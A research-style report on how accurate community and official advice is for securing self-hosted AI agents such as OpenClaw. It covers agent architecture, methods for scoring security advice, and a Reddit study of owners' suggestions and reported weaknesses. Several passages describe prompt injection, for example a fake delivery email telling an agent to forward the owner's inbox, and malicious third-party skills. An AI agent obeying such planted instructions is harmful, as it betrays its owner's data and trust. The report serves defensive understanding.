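# How accurate community advice on securing self-hosted AI agents is

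## What a self-hosted agent is and where its owners get advice

A self-hosted AI agent is a program that runs on its owner's computer or rented server and uses a language model to read messages and files and act through tools. The owner usually talks to it from an ordinary chat app. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of summarising the owner's recent conversations and making a to-do list, and finding a refrigerator that suits a small flat and a fixed budget. A chatbot could answer either request with text, but an agent can also schedule the meetings on the list and send the follow-up messages.

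The best-known agent of this kind is OpenClaw, an open-source project that appeared in November 2025 and was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. To be useful, it needs access to its owner's files and accounts, so its flaws can do serious damage. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that it had more than 100 published vulnerabilities by late April 2026, five of them critical. OpenClaw has its own security documentation, but many owners rely on forum comments, tutorials and hardening guides, so the safety of their agents depends a good deal on whether that advice is right.

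### One message, step by step

Pirch and colleagues trace how an OpenClaw-type agent handles a request to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The owner types the request into a chat app such as Telegram. The app delivers it to the gateway, the always-running OpenClaw process that receives messages, applies access rules and passes work to the model and its tools. The gateway checks whether to accept messages from this sender. If so, OpenClaw gathers what the model will need, including the conversation so far, stored notes about the owner (here, the town where they live) and descriptions of the available tools. It sends this with the request to the language model, which may run on a company's servers or on the owner's machine.

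The model uses the spreadsheet only through the agent program. It returns structured text that names a tool, such as the weather service, and supplies the settings, such as the owner's town. The program runs that tool, adds the forecast to the list of messages and calls the model again. This time the reply may name the spreadsheet tool. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches its step limit. The gateway then sends a closing message back to the chat.

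The owner's request, the text of a web page and the output of a tool all go into the model's next input together. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing of trusted and untrusted text in all four agents they examined. OpenClaw also keeps transcripts and memory files after a task ends, so a planted instruction can affect later sessions, as Jin and colleagues point out.

### Three questions for the owner

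OpenClaw's maintainers concede in the security guide they had online in May 2026 that no setup is perfectly secure. They ask owners to be deliberate about who can talk to the agent, where it may act and what it can touch.

By default, OpenClaw uses pairing to control who can send the agent direct messages. An unknown sender receives a short code, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves that sender. The maintainers put this check ahead of more sophisticated defences because most failures they see are simple cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Everyone allowed to message an agent can direct it to use the same permissions, so if a couple share a bot that has access to one partner's email, the other partner can ask it to read that email. The guide is written for gateways that each have one trusted owner or one group of people who trust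 each other.

Loopback is the address a machine uses to connect to itself, and other machines cannot reach it directly. An owner can use loopback to open the agent's control page in a browser on the same computer, but not from a phone on the same home Wi-Fi. OpenClaw's gateway listens only on loopback by default, except in some installations discussed below.

Strangers who can't message the agent may still be able to trigger it through prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or file that the model treats as an instruction from its owner. For example, the owner might ask for a summary of the morning's email, and one message, made to look like a delivery notice, might include an instruction to forward the inbox to another address. The model may follow it. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that this can happen even when only the owner can message the agent, because the hostile text is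 in material the agent reads for the owner.

What the agent can do depends on its tools, which may run commands, change files, operate a browser or send messages, and on its skills. A skill is an add-on of instructions, and often code, that gives the agent a new ability. It describes how to reach a result, and the model chooses which tools to use along the way. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can therefore lead to different actions on different days. One popular skill, Gog, covers Gmail, Google Calendar, Drive and Contacts. Owners find skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. On OpenClaw's *Skills* page, the maintainers advise owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

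An agent's abilities, such as reading files, are separate from its reach, which is what it can use them on, such as particular folders. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent's tools can reach. If the sandbox contains only a folder of holiday photographs, the agent can sort them but cannot open the tax returns stored next to that folder. In OpenClaw the sandbox is opt-in, and without it commands run directly on the machine that hosts the gateway.

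All this rests on an old rule of computer security, least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a weather skill, which doesn't need access to private email. The tutorial *Growing Exoskeletons 2.5* borrows another example from the entrepreneur Rahul Sood, who asks readers to imagine a remote assistant they have never met and decide what access to give that person on the first day. Few people would hand over their bank credentials and email password, but the tutorial complains that most agent setups do.

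### OpenClaw and its relatives

Many projects are related to OpenClaw. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) groups Nanobot, NanoClaw, PicoClaw and ZeroClaw as lightweight alternatives that keep selected features and drop much of the rest. ZeroClaw is a single program written in the Rust programming language. It connects to more than 70 model providers and 30 messaging channels, according to *ZeroClaw*, a page in the software directory OpenAlternative. Security is a main design goal of IronClaw. NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, adds a protective layer around an existing agent. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is a general-purpose assistant like OpenClaw and its closest rival in popularity.

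Most of the evidence nonetheless concerns OpenClaw, largely because of its popularity. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code. In September 2026 it had roughly 389,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), compared with about 243,000 for Hermes, according to ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026). *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) notes that recent security studies have used OpenClaw as the representative local agent, whereas the available evidence on the lightweight group is mainly code repositories and official documentation.

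Findings about OpenClaw do not necessarily apply to other agents. Pirch and colleagues compared four agents in spring 2026 and found that NemoClaw started the whole agent inside a sandbox and filtered its network traffic, while OpenClaw 2026.4.15 had partial sandboxing and no network filter. An owner who switches between the two but keeps the same checklist may repeat work the software already does or assume a protection that is missing.

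### The advice an owner meets

Forum comments are the least formal source. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected security suggestions from Reddit communities devoted to OpenClaw and had to separate them from jokes, vague opinions and plugs for tools. Commenters seldom gain anything beyond votes and standing in the group, but readers cannot easily tell whether someone recommending a tool also wrote it.

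Personal tutorials are longer and carry the name of a person or brand. They bring their writers readers and sometimes money. The CyberSec Guru's *How to Install OpenClaw (Moltbot) Securely* opens with a request for donations. *OpenClaw Security Checklist* promotes a free "Security Dashboard" skill alongside its advice, which gives readers another add-on to trust. freeCodeCamp's *How to Deploy Your Own 24x7 AI Agent using OpenClaw* directs readers to one hosting platform, Sevalla, and to a software image that the tutorial's author prepared. Another freeCodeCamp tutorial, *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, complains that most such tutorials treat security threats as a footnote.

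Guides on code-sharing sites look more like software. MajorCommotion's *OpenClaw setup guide* (2026) gives a version number, a date of last revision (27 April 2026) and the basis for its advice, about two months of running the agent. These details, which tutorials often lack, help readers judge whether the guide is still current. The author asks satisfied readers to star the repository, which raises its visibility and the author's reputation. Academics also publish advice. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) condenses seven defences into a one-page card for people with no technical background. Its authors stand to gain citations and, if the card spreads, influence.

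Companies write a large share of what a search turns up. Posts from hosting firms range from GoDaddy's *How does OpenClaw work*, which describes the software's parts in detail, to Tencent Cloud's *OpenClaw Complete Deployment Guide*, which describes OpenClaw as a file-sharing platform. These firms want to rent out the server the agent will run on, so they have little reason to suggest that readers not install it. The newsletter guide *How to Harden OpenClaw Security*, whose author compares the rest of its advice to teaching people to juggle chainsaws more safely, does suggest this to anyone whose rules exclude experimental tools.

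Security companies sell protection, so they benefit when readers take the danger seriously, but their posts can still contain useful evidence. Auth0, which sells login and identity services, published a five-step guide that includes the sensible warning not to put a personal bot in a group chat. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, examined skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious ones that the registry's screening had not blocked. The commercial motive is harder to set aside in a list of the 16 best OpenClaw skills from Firecrawl, a web-scraping company. Firecrawl cites download counts among its criteria and puts its own product first, with a dash where the next entries have a download count.

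Some advice has no human author. ClawBeat, a news site about OpenClaw and the source of the star counts above, publishes summaries of other people's articles, labels them as AI-generated and links to its own ClawHub skill at the foot of the page. One summary, ClawBeat's *Openclaw Was The Biggest Github Project, But What Happened?* (2026), spends four paragraphs on an article that the site's software could not open. Owners can also ask a chatbot, whose operator gains a user or a subscription. Earlier research found that even the most sophisticated models then available did not give consistently accurate digital-safety advice, but those tests predate the models an owner would consult in late 2026, so they do not show how good current answers are.

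### Why people ask strangers

A forum has an advantage over a guide because somebody there may answer a person's specific question. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (Thomas, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google, is the largest study of why people seek this kind of help. The team searched more than two billion Reddit posts from January 2021 to December 2025 for requests for help with digital privacy, safety or security. Nine researchers agreed on a definition of such requests, and the team labelled 2,000 posts by hand and used most of those labels to train a version of Google's Gemini model. They used the model to locate communities where such requests occur, then to classify the 118 million posts in 5,425 of those communities, and found about four million requests.

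To check the result, two people read a random sample of 322 of those posts and confirmed 300, a precision of 93%. The team also estimates that the model caught 93% of real requests, but this estimate is weaker because it rests only on the hand-labelled posts. Nobody could read enough of the rejected posts to check it.

The researchers then read 250 requests closely. In 66% of them, the writer wanted to understand a situation, such as whether something was safe or why it had happened. In 40% the writer wanted guidance on what to do next, and in 19% reassurance or other emotional support (a post could fall into several categories). More than half concerned a specific platform or tool, and writers often listed what they had already tried. One person with a hacked gaming account had already followed the standard advice by changing the password, logging out every device and turning on two-factor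 authentication, but the intruder was still getting in. Thomas and colleagues conclude that short lists of best practices, written for everybody, cannot meet needs like these.

Questions about agents are plausibly of the same kind. Whether other machines can reach an OpenClaw gateway depends on how the owner installed it. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, as of October 2026, a regular installation listens only on loopback, meaning it accepts connections only from the same machine. The container images (ready-made packages that many people use on rented servers) listen more widely by default and need to be protected by a login. A tutorial that gives only the first default will mislead a reader who used a container image, but a forum regular could catch the mistake by asking how the reader installed OpenClaw.

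That step from general digital safety to agents is an inference. The most common subjects in the Google data were scams (29%), account access (21%) and privacy tools (19%), and the data end in December 2025, within weeks of OpenClaw's release. The researchers collected only the opening post of each thread, so their four million requests show what people ask but not whether the replies were correct.

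## How researchers judge the quality of security advice

To check whether security advice is right, researchers have to collect it, split it into individual recommendations and assess each one. *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles, Warford et al., 2020) did this for general advice about staying safe online. The documents it evaluated date from 2017, long before anyone ran OpenClaw at home, so its method is more useful than its conclusions for judging advice about agents.

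Researchers have assessed security advice in three ways. Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader understands the text. Actionability is whether that reader can carry out an advice item, meaning one recommended action such as "use a password manager". Efficacy is whether carrying out the item reduces risk. Advice can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, documents about storing data were among the easier ones to read, but people had little confidence that they could carry out the recommendations.

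### Collecting the advice

To get searches that ordinary people might make, the team first paid 50 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for money) to write queries about digital security. Half of the workers named topics that interested them and wrote queries for each. The others read the start of a security news story and wrote queries about its subject. The team removed duplicates and off-topic entries, then took the top 20 Google results for each of the remaining 110 queries. They also asked ten security researchers, university IT staff and librarians to recommend websites, and collected the advice on those sites.

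This produced 1,896 documents. Crowdworkers then removed those that were not mainly about online security, privacy or safety, which left 1,264. Two researchers read these and recorded every action that a document told its reader to take. Both annotated the same 165 documents to check that their annotations were consistent, then divided up the rest. Of the 1,264 documents, 229 were advertisements and 421 recommended no action. The remaining 614 contained 374 different advice items, which appeared 2,780 times in all.

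The team then recruited 1,586 members of the public, roughly matched to the US population, and 41 security professionals to rate the advice it had found.

### Can readers understand it and do it?

Redmiles and colleagues measured comprehensibility with a Cloze test, in which readers fill in words that have been removed from a text at regular intervals. Someone who follows the text can usually work out the missing words. In this version, readers chose each word from a list that included four grammatically plausible wrong answers, two from a dictionary of security terms and two from a general dictionary. Readers therefore couldn't find the answer just by choosing the only technical word.

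Three people took the test for each document, and their score was the percentage of gaps they filled correctly. *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education* (Redmiles, 2019), a dissertation that covers the same study in more detail, treats a score below 50% as low comprehension, 50–60% as partial and 60% or more as sufficient. The average document scored 47.9%, and only 27% of documents reached 60%. A separate group rated only 13% of the documents hard to read, so asking readers whether a guide is clear is evidently a poor substitute for testing them.

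Documents about network security had the lowest average score of any topic, at 41.2%. This is a bad sign for agent owners, since much of the advice they see is about ports, addresses and remote access. Pages from security forums scored below 40%, but forums supplied only two of the 374 advice items. People who run their own agent may know more about computers than the average American who took the test.

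For actionability, members of the public answered four questions about each item, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very":

- How confident are you that you could do this?
- How time-consuming would it be?
- How disruptive would it be?
- How difficult would it be?

The questions overlap but measure different things. Moving an agent to a spare computer might take a weekend but cause no further trouble. Making the agent ask before every action might interrupt its owner all day, even if it takes only a minute to set up.

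People were at least somewhat confident that they could carry out about three quarters of the items. Another 49 items got the worst rating on at least one question, including standard recommendations such as using a password manager and using unique passwords. Putting smart-home devices on their own network got the worst rating on all four questions. That advice is similar to the common suggestion to keep an agent away from the owner's other machines, which may also be harder to follow than the people who suggest it assume.

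These ratings are predictions. Nobody in the study actually set up a separate network, and watching people try would be a stronger test.

### Eighty-nine per cent effective

The 41 professionals who rated efficacy each had to have either a security certification or at least two kinds of practical experience, such as competing in hacking contests and testing systems by trying to break into them. Most worked in the field, and only three were academics. Three experts rated each piece of advice, judging whether following it would make a typical user safer, less safe or neither. If they chose safer, they also estimated how much the risk would fall, how highly they would prioritise the advice and how long it would stay useful.

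The experts considered 333 of the 374 items (89%) effective. All three raters agreed on 248 of these, and two out of three agreed on the other 85. They were hardly more selective when they set priorities. Redmiles reports that 118 items had a median rating of "top 5" and another 25 had a higher one, so 143 actions were supposedly among the five most important things a user could do.

The study's design partly explains this. The experts saw items in random batches of ten, so they never had to choose among all 374, and one expert's top five can reasonably differ from another's. The team found no significant difference in priorities between experts who had seen more of the list and those who had seen less. Still, the ratings give little help to a reader who wants to know what to do first.

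The ratings on passwords are more worrying. All three experts who rated the advice to keep a password unless someone has compromised it called it harmful, and their median estimate was that it would increase a user's risk by 30%. The experts gave their ratings in 2019. Redmiles and colleagues point out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidelines are a standard reference on passwords, had in 2017 dropped the old advice to change passwords regularly. The ratings were also inconsistent. All three experts who rated using a password manager thought it was effective, but the three who rated the advice not to use one gave three different answers.

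Expert opinion, including the 89% figure, therefore shows how much of the advice professionals believe in, not how much of it works. Experts can also agree and still be wrong if they all learned the same rule years ago. The experts in this study agreed well by the usual statistical standards, but their unanimous verdict on passwords did not match the current guidelines.

Redmiles and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem is unfalsifiability. If somebody breaks into a computer, the owner knows that the defences failed, but if nobody does, the owner can't tell which of 20 precautions made the difference, or whether any did. Almost any precaution might help against some attack, so experts keep adding advice and rarely withdraw any. The researchers propose comparing how often people who follow different practices get hacked.

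Measuring how many break-ins a piece of security advice prevents over a year would be slow and expensive for self-hosted agents, but testing whether a recommended setting works is easier. Many items of advice tell the owner to change a setting, and a tester can install the software, make the change and check the result. For example, if the change is supposed to stop other machines from connecting to the gateway, the tester can try to connect from another machine.

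Advice on securing agents also goes out of date faster than general security advice. The experts expected most of the general advice to remain useful for at least five years and none of it to expire within one. OpenClaw is about a year old and has already been renamed twice.

### Advice that gives no instructions

Security advice can sound practical without telling the reader what to do. In *Security Best Practices*, Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot (2022) looked for this problem in advice about the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday objects with a network connection, such as door locks and thermostats. The UK government had compiled the advice from 69 documents, and 1,013 items remained after the researchers removed exact duplicates.

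The researchers counted a piece of advice as actionable only if it involved a known, unambiguous series of steps that its intended reader would understand. By this definition, a strong password is an outcome, while enforcing a minimum length of eight characters is an action that helps achieve it. Only 32% of the items met this definition. One that failed was advice for manufacturers to use "standard cryptographic algorithms" without specifying which ones or how to use them.

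Even specialists found the items hard to sort. When two of the researchers assigned categories directly, they agreed on only 30–40% of their test items. They then built a decision tree of 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the item is clear and focused, and whether it describes or implies any steps. Using the tree, three researchers averaged 73% agreement on a final test of 20 items. The scoring was lenient, though, because each researcher could give a second answer when a question seemed to go both ways, and neighbouring categories counted as a match. One researcher then sorted all 1,013 items alone, so the 32% is best treated as a rough figure.

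Barrera and colleagues' finding about IoT advice is also compatible with Redmiles and colleagues' finding that people felt able to carry out three quarters of general security advice. Barrera and colleagues judged the wording of advice that was mostly for manufacturers, while Redmiles and colleagues asked ordinary people how hard each action seemed. Redmiles and colleagues had also discarded documents that gave the reader nothing to do.

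The distinction between outcomes and actions is useful for advice about agents. "Secure your gateway" is an outcome, while "set the gateway to listen only on loopback" is an action. An outcome can still help readers who know how to reach it, especially if they can check that they succeeded. Barrera and colleagues give the example of wiping a previous owner's personal data from a device, which somebody can verify by inspecting the memory.

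Researchers also have to split some advice into parts before they can judge it. Bellman (2022), in *Systematic Analysis and Comparison of Security Advice as Datasets*, found five separate topics in a UK guideline titled "Keep software updated", from delivering updates securely to isolating devices that can't receive them. A single verdict would hide any differences in quality between these topics.

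### Experts change their minds and ignore their own advice

Repeated surveys show that opinions about security advice change over time. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Replication*, repeated a survey that other researchers ran in 2014 and 2018. They surveyed 75 experts and 990 members of the US public, and briefly interviewed another 35 experts. Over the decade, two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, became much more popular. Antivirus software became less popular. It was one of the public's three most common security habits in both earlier surveys, but by 2024 only 17% of the public put it among their own top three.

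The experts still disagreed about much of the advice. On a five-point scale, 48% rated using antivirus software as good advice for people without technical knowledge, 32% rated it as poor and the rest chose the middle. They were similarly divided over whether to tell people not to write passwords on paper. If a study used only three of these experts, its results could easily depend on which three it used.

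Experts' own behaviour is no better a guide. Four out of five experts thought it was good advice not to open email attachments from unknown senders, but only 11% said they followed it themselves. They also rated automatic software updates more highly than any other item, yet they were less likely than the public to have their operating system update itself (32% against 39%). Someone who can recognise a dangerous attachment may safely break a rule that protects a beginner, so a tutorial based on how its author runs their own agent may leave out precautions that its readers need.

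The survey has its own weaknesses. Of the 75 experts, 48 came through the researchers' personal contacts, and nearly all lived in Europe. The experts also gave each piece of advice a single score for both effectiveness and realism, so a low score might mean that the advice doesn't work, or that it works but nobody will follow it. Ortloff and colleagues knew this and accepted it to keep the survey short. A study of agent advice should score the two separately, because advice that doesn't work should be dropped, while advice that works but is too difficult needs better instructions or software.

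### A scoring scheme for agent advice

The scheme below is this report's own, and nobody has tested it yet. It keeps the step of splitting guides into single items, but requires evidence for each verdict instead of relying on an expert's general impression.

The scorer judges each item against one named threat, for one product and version. Many items can't be clearly judged right or wrong without a named threat. Binding to loopback, for example, limits network access but does nothing against prompt injection. If a guide recommends it for both purposes, the scorer records two claims and judges them separately.

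There are five possible verdicts. The examples in the table are made up, though the facts about OpenClaw behind them are real.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The item reduces the named risk on the product and version in question. | "Keep pairing on" to stop strangers from giving the agent orders by direct message. |
| Correct under a stated condition | The item works only in some circumstances, which the scorer must write down. | "Leave the network setting at its default" to keep other machines out. As of October 2026, this works for a regular OpenClaw installation but not for the container images. |
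| Out of date | The item used to work, but a change in the software or in the evidence has overtaken it. | "Turn on" a protective setting that the current version no longer has. |
| Ineffective | The item makes no real difference to the named risk. | "Set the gateway to loopback" to stop prompt injection by email. |
| Harmful | The item leaves the owner less safe than doing nothing. | "Let anyone message the agent" to avoid the trouble of approving senders. |

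Some obsolete advice is now also dangerous. The scorer marks it as harmful, because the owner most needs to know about the danger, and notes when it stopped being correct.

As evidence, the scorer can use the project's documentation for the relevant version, its source code, a published experiment or a test on a fresh installation, and should record which. A test is usually more convincing than documentation, which describes how the software is meant to behave. If the evidence is inconclusive, the scorer gives the item no verdict, and the study reports how many items had none. Without this option, scorers would be tempted to assume, as the 41 experts did, that anything sensible-sounding helps a little.

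The verdict covers only efficacy. Three more scores cover other ways a guide can mislead. The scores are kept separate because strength in one area would hide weakness in another if they were combined into a single total.

Researchers judge **omissions** across the whole guide. Before reading any guides, they decide which subjects a complete one should cover, such as who can message the agent, network exposure, permissions, prompt injection, add-ons and updates. They then count the subjects that are missing. This is fair only for texts that present themselves as complete, so a forum comment that answers one question about a login error should not be faulted for leaving out prompt injection.

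**Stated certainty** measures how strongly the author makes each claim. A claim is conditional if it names the circumstances in which it holds. The scorer also flags outright promises, such as "this makes your agent completely safe". Comparing this score with the verdict shows where an author is overconfident, meaning they claim more protection than the evidence or the stated conditions support. Interviews would be better for learning why an author left a condition out, which the comparison can't show.

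**Checkability** is whether the guide gives the reader a way to see if the step worked. An item gets no points if it offers no check, one point if it tells the reader to check without describing the right result, and two if it does both. For the loopback setting on a home computer, a two-point guide might tell the owner to try opening the agent's control page from a phone on the same Wi-Fi, and say that it should not load. If the page loads, other machines can still reach the gateway. If it doesn't, that suggests the setting worked but doesn't prove it, because the phone may have lost its connection.

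The scheme leaves out comprehensibility and actionability because a scorer can't judge them without input from readers, which the original study used.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that researchers want to know what share of the advice about OpenClaw is correct. All the results in this example are invented.

Researchers first have to decide whether to count each different item of advice once or every time it appears. In the general security study, the experts judged 33 of the 374 different items (8.8%) to be useless or harmful, but these items made up only 3% of the 2,780 appearances. The 8.8% describes the variety of advice in circulation, while the 3% is closer to what a reader is likely to see. The researchers in this example want to measure what readers see, so they draw a random sample from a list of every appearance of every item.

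The size of the sample depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the standard formula is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, and e is the margin of error, 0.05. The true share p is unknown, so the researchers use 0.5, which gives the largest and therefore safest sample size. The result is 384.16, which they round up to 385 items.

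This assumes that the items are independent, but items from the same guide are not. An author who misunderstands one network setting may well misunderstand the next. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of items from each guide and r is how similar items in the same guide are, from 0 to 1. With five items per guide and a modest r of 0.1, the researchers would need 1.4 times as many items, or 539. They can avoid this by taking only one item from each guide, and the rest of the example assumes that they do. Copied guides cause the same problem, because 20 copies of one tutorial give only one author's opinion.

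The margin of error also applies only to the whole sample. If 77 of the 385 items concern prompt injection, the margin for that subject alone is about 11 percentage points.

Next, the researchers check whether two people applying the scheme reach the same verdicts. For example, two coders might independently judge the same 100 items and agree on 80. They would agree on some of those by chance, particularly if both call most items correct. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each coder had given the same number of each verdict, but to items at random.

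| Verdict | Coder A | Coder B | Expected agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 46 | 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.230 |
| Correct under a stated condition | 30 | 32 | 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.096 |
| Out of date | 10 | 12 | 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 |
| Ineffective | 6 | 7 | 0.06 × 0.07 = 0.004 |
| Harmful | 4 | 3 | 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.001 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0.343 |

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

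(0.80 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The three pairs of researchers who tested the IoT decision tree scored between 0.59 and 0.74, even with their lenient rules. Ortloff and colleagues were stricter when they sorted written survey answers, discussing and recoding until they reached at least 0.8. To meet that standard, the coders in this example should go over their 20 disagreements, clarify the instructions and try again on new items, where they would need to agree on 87 out of 100 if the spread of verdicts stayed the same.

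Researchers should also look at the harmful items one by one. Mistakes would matter most on these items, but they are so rare that two coders could disagree about every one and still get a respectable kappa.

Once the coders are consistent, they judge the full sample and find that 150 of the 385 items are correct, 140 are correct under a stated condition, 45 are out of date, 30 are ineffective and 20 are harmful. The researchers could report that 39% of the advice is correct or, if they include the conditionally correct items, that 75% is correct at least some of the time.

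The certainty scores help to interpret that gap. Suppose that 260 of the 385 items make their claim unconditionally, and that 91 of these are correct only under a condition. Then 35% of the unconditional claims (91 of 260) leave out a condition, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This figure tells a reader how likely a flat statement in a guide is to have an unstated condition. For someone who wants to improve the guides, it is more useful to know how often authors leave out a condition when there is one, which is 65% of the time (91 of the 140 items that depend on a condition).

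## What the community recommends and what it leaves out

Akhond and colleagues at York University in Toronto collected 543 security suggestions that Reddit users gave one another about OpenClaw in 2026. Their catalogue is good evidence of what owners hear from other owners, but because the team sorted the suggestions by subject without testing whether any of them work, it is no evidence that the advice is right.

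### From 25,000 posts to 543 suggestions

The researchers downloaded more than 25,000 posts, published between January and July 2026, from 13 Reddit forums on OpenClaw and closely related subjects. With replies, there were 175,984 entries, too many to read by hand. So they wrote a prompt describing security-relevant posts, developed it on 20 examples, and ran it on two openly available language models, GPT-OSS:20B and Qwen-3:32B. Both models flagged 1,218 posts. People then reviewed all of these and kept the 162 that described a concrete security concern.

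The prompt favoured inclusion because a human reader can discard an irrelevant post but can't recover one that the models have filtered out. The researchers checked several samples of rejected posts, including 200 that both models had rejected, and found nothing relevant. Even with no relevant posts in a sample of 200, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5% (the 95% limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). If both models rejected most of the roughly 24,000 discarded posts, as many as 360 relevant ones could be among them, more than twice the number the team kept. Akhond and colleagues therefore call their counts lower bounds.

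The 162 posts had 1,787 comments. A language model picked out 462 that might contain advice, and people kept 315 of those, which contained 543 separate suggestions. To qualify, a comment had to recommend something concrete, such as a setting, a restriction or a way of handling passwords. The IoT study was stricter and required a known series of steps. One comment that qualified reads "Create your own skills. Don't trust anything on that store." The advice about the store is easy to follow, but a beginner would need far more help to create skills.

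Two people judged each item independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed exactly on 526 of 543 suggestions, with a kappa of 0.92. The published figures cover only the items the team kept, so they don't show how often the two disagreed about what to discard. High agreement also doesn't show that the suggestions work, because two people can agree that a comment recommends a container without knowing whether the container would help.

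A more important limit is that the researchers took suggestions only from comments under security-relevant posts. A full hardening guide published as a post would add nothing to the 543 suggestions, although replies to it could. A warning about administrator rights in an ordinary installation thread would probably not count either. Reddit also attracts people whose agents have failed visibly, while owners who don't know that somebody copied their keys have nothing to post about.

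### Seven kinds of advice

Akhond and colleagues grouped the suggestions into seven strategies. The examples below paraphrase comments they quote or advice they describe.

| Strategy | Share of suggestions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | 27% | Give the agent its own GitHub token that only lets it propose code changes. |
| Isolation | 17% | Run the agent in a container with read-only permissions. |
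| Monitoring | 14% | Record what the agent does so that people can audit it afterwards. |
| Skill trust | 12% | Write your own skills instead of installing other people's. |
| Credentials | 10% | Keep real passwords and keys out of experimental set-ups. |
| Human approval | 10% | Have the agent ask before it changes anything. |
| Network restriction | 10% | Keep the agent's interfaces off the public internet. |

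The shares are based on the number of suggestions, not the number of people who made them. Least privilege accounts for roughly 147 suggestions and each of the last three strategies for about 54, but a fair number of the suggestions for any of these strategies could come from a single long thread or one commenter with a long list.

### What owners and developers report going wrong

The researchers also catalogued the problems behind the advice, using the 162 Reddit posts and 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository, where users and developers report faults. They started with 358 issues labelled as security-related and dropped those that described no concrete concern.

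They matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses run by the non-profit MITRE. One report could count several times. For example, one Reddit post described an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, passwords in plain text and insufficient logs. They found 521 instances of 59 types of weakness, which they grouped into eight categories.

| Category | Instances | Share | Example |
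|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An agent sends messages that its owner never authorised. |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Chats, keys or files become visible to the wrong people. |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | A hostile web page steers the agent. |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | A malicious skill runs code with the agent's permissions. |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | The agent stores logins in ordinary text files. |
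| Network | 22 | 4.2% | A service listens on a public address. |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | An agent repeats a failed task all night and runs up a bill. |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | After an incident, the owner has no record of what happened. |

An entry in this table means a report contained evidence of the weakness. The researchers did not confirm that an attacker could exploit it.

### Comparing the advice with the problems

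Monitoring makes up 14% of the suggestions and 3.5% of the weaknesses, but this gap doesn't show that commenters recommend it too often. All the suggestions come from Reddit, whereas 192 of the 521 weaknesses come from GitHub. A busy thread can also add dozens of suggestions about a problem that counts as one weakness. In addition, good logs are useful after almost any kind of incident, even if missing logs didn't cause it.

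The category names are also misleading. Network weaknesses look rare at 4.2%, but the researchers labelled the open gateway in their worked example as an access problem. Someone who read only the percentages might conclude that exposed gateways hardly matter.

Injection is the clearest example of a subject that appears in the list of weaknesses but not in the list of strategies. It accounts for a sixth of the weaknesses, and some of the commenters' advice still applies to it. Akhond and colleagues connect it with several strategies, particularly monitoring and approval. Least privilege and isolation also limit what a manipulated agent can do. The category is broader than prompt injection, and many of the GitHub reports in it concern ordinary programming mistakes, such as failing to check input, which an owner can fix only by installing a corrected version.

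The seven strategies also leave out spending limits. One Reddit user's agent got stuck overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, in six hours. The one-page card in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* does recommend prepaid credit and a monthly limit, so that the agent stops when the money runs out.

Updating, backup and recovery after a break-in are not named as strategies either. Individual comments may still mention them. For instance, the researchers write that monitoring makes an agent's behaviour "recoverable", so the monitoring group may include some advice on recovery. But someone who read only the seven headings would not learn to install updates, keep a backup or rebuild a compromised agent.

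### Official guidance as a comparison

Several governments and Microsoft published advice on agents in 2026. In February, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) set out a five-point minimum for people who decide to run the software despite Microsoft's warnings. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, issued an alert about OpenClaw on 10 March and published a fuller guide with an industry association on 22 March.

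In May, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which covers agents in general and is written for organisations. The same month, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), which draws on the experience of government bodies and companies that had tried the software. Two weeks later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) condensed that guidance into its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), which has separate lists for individuals and organisations.

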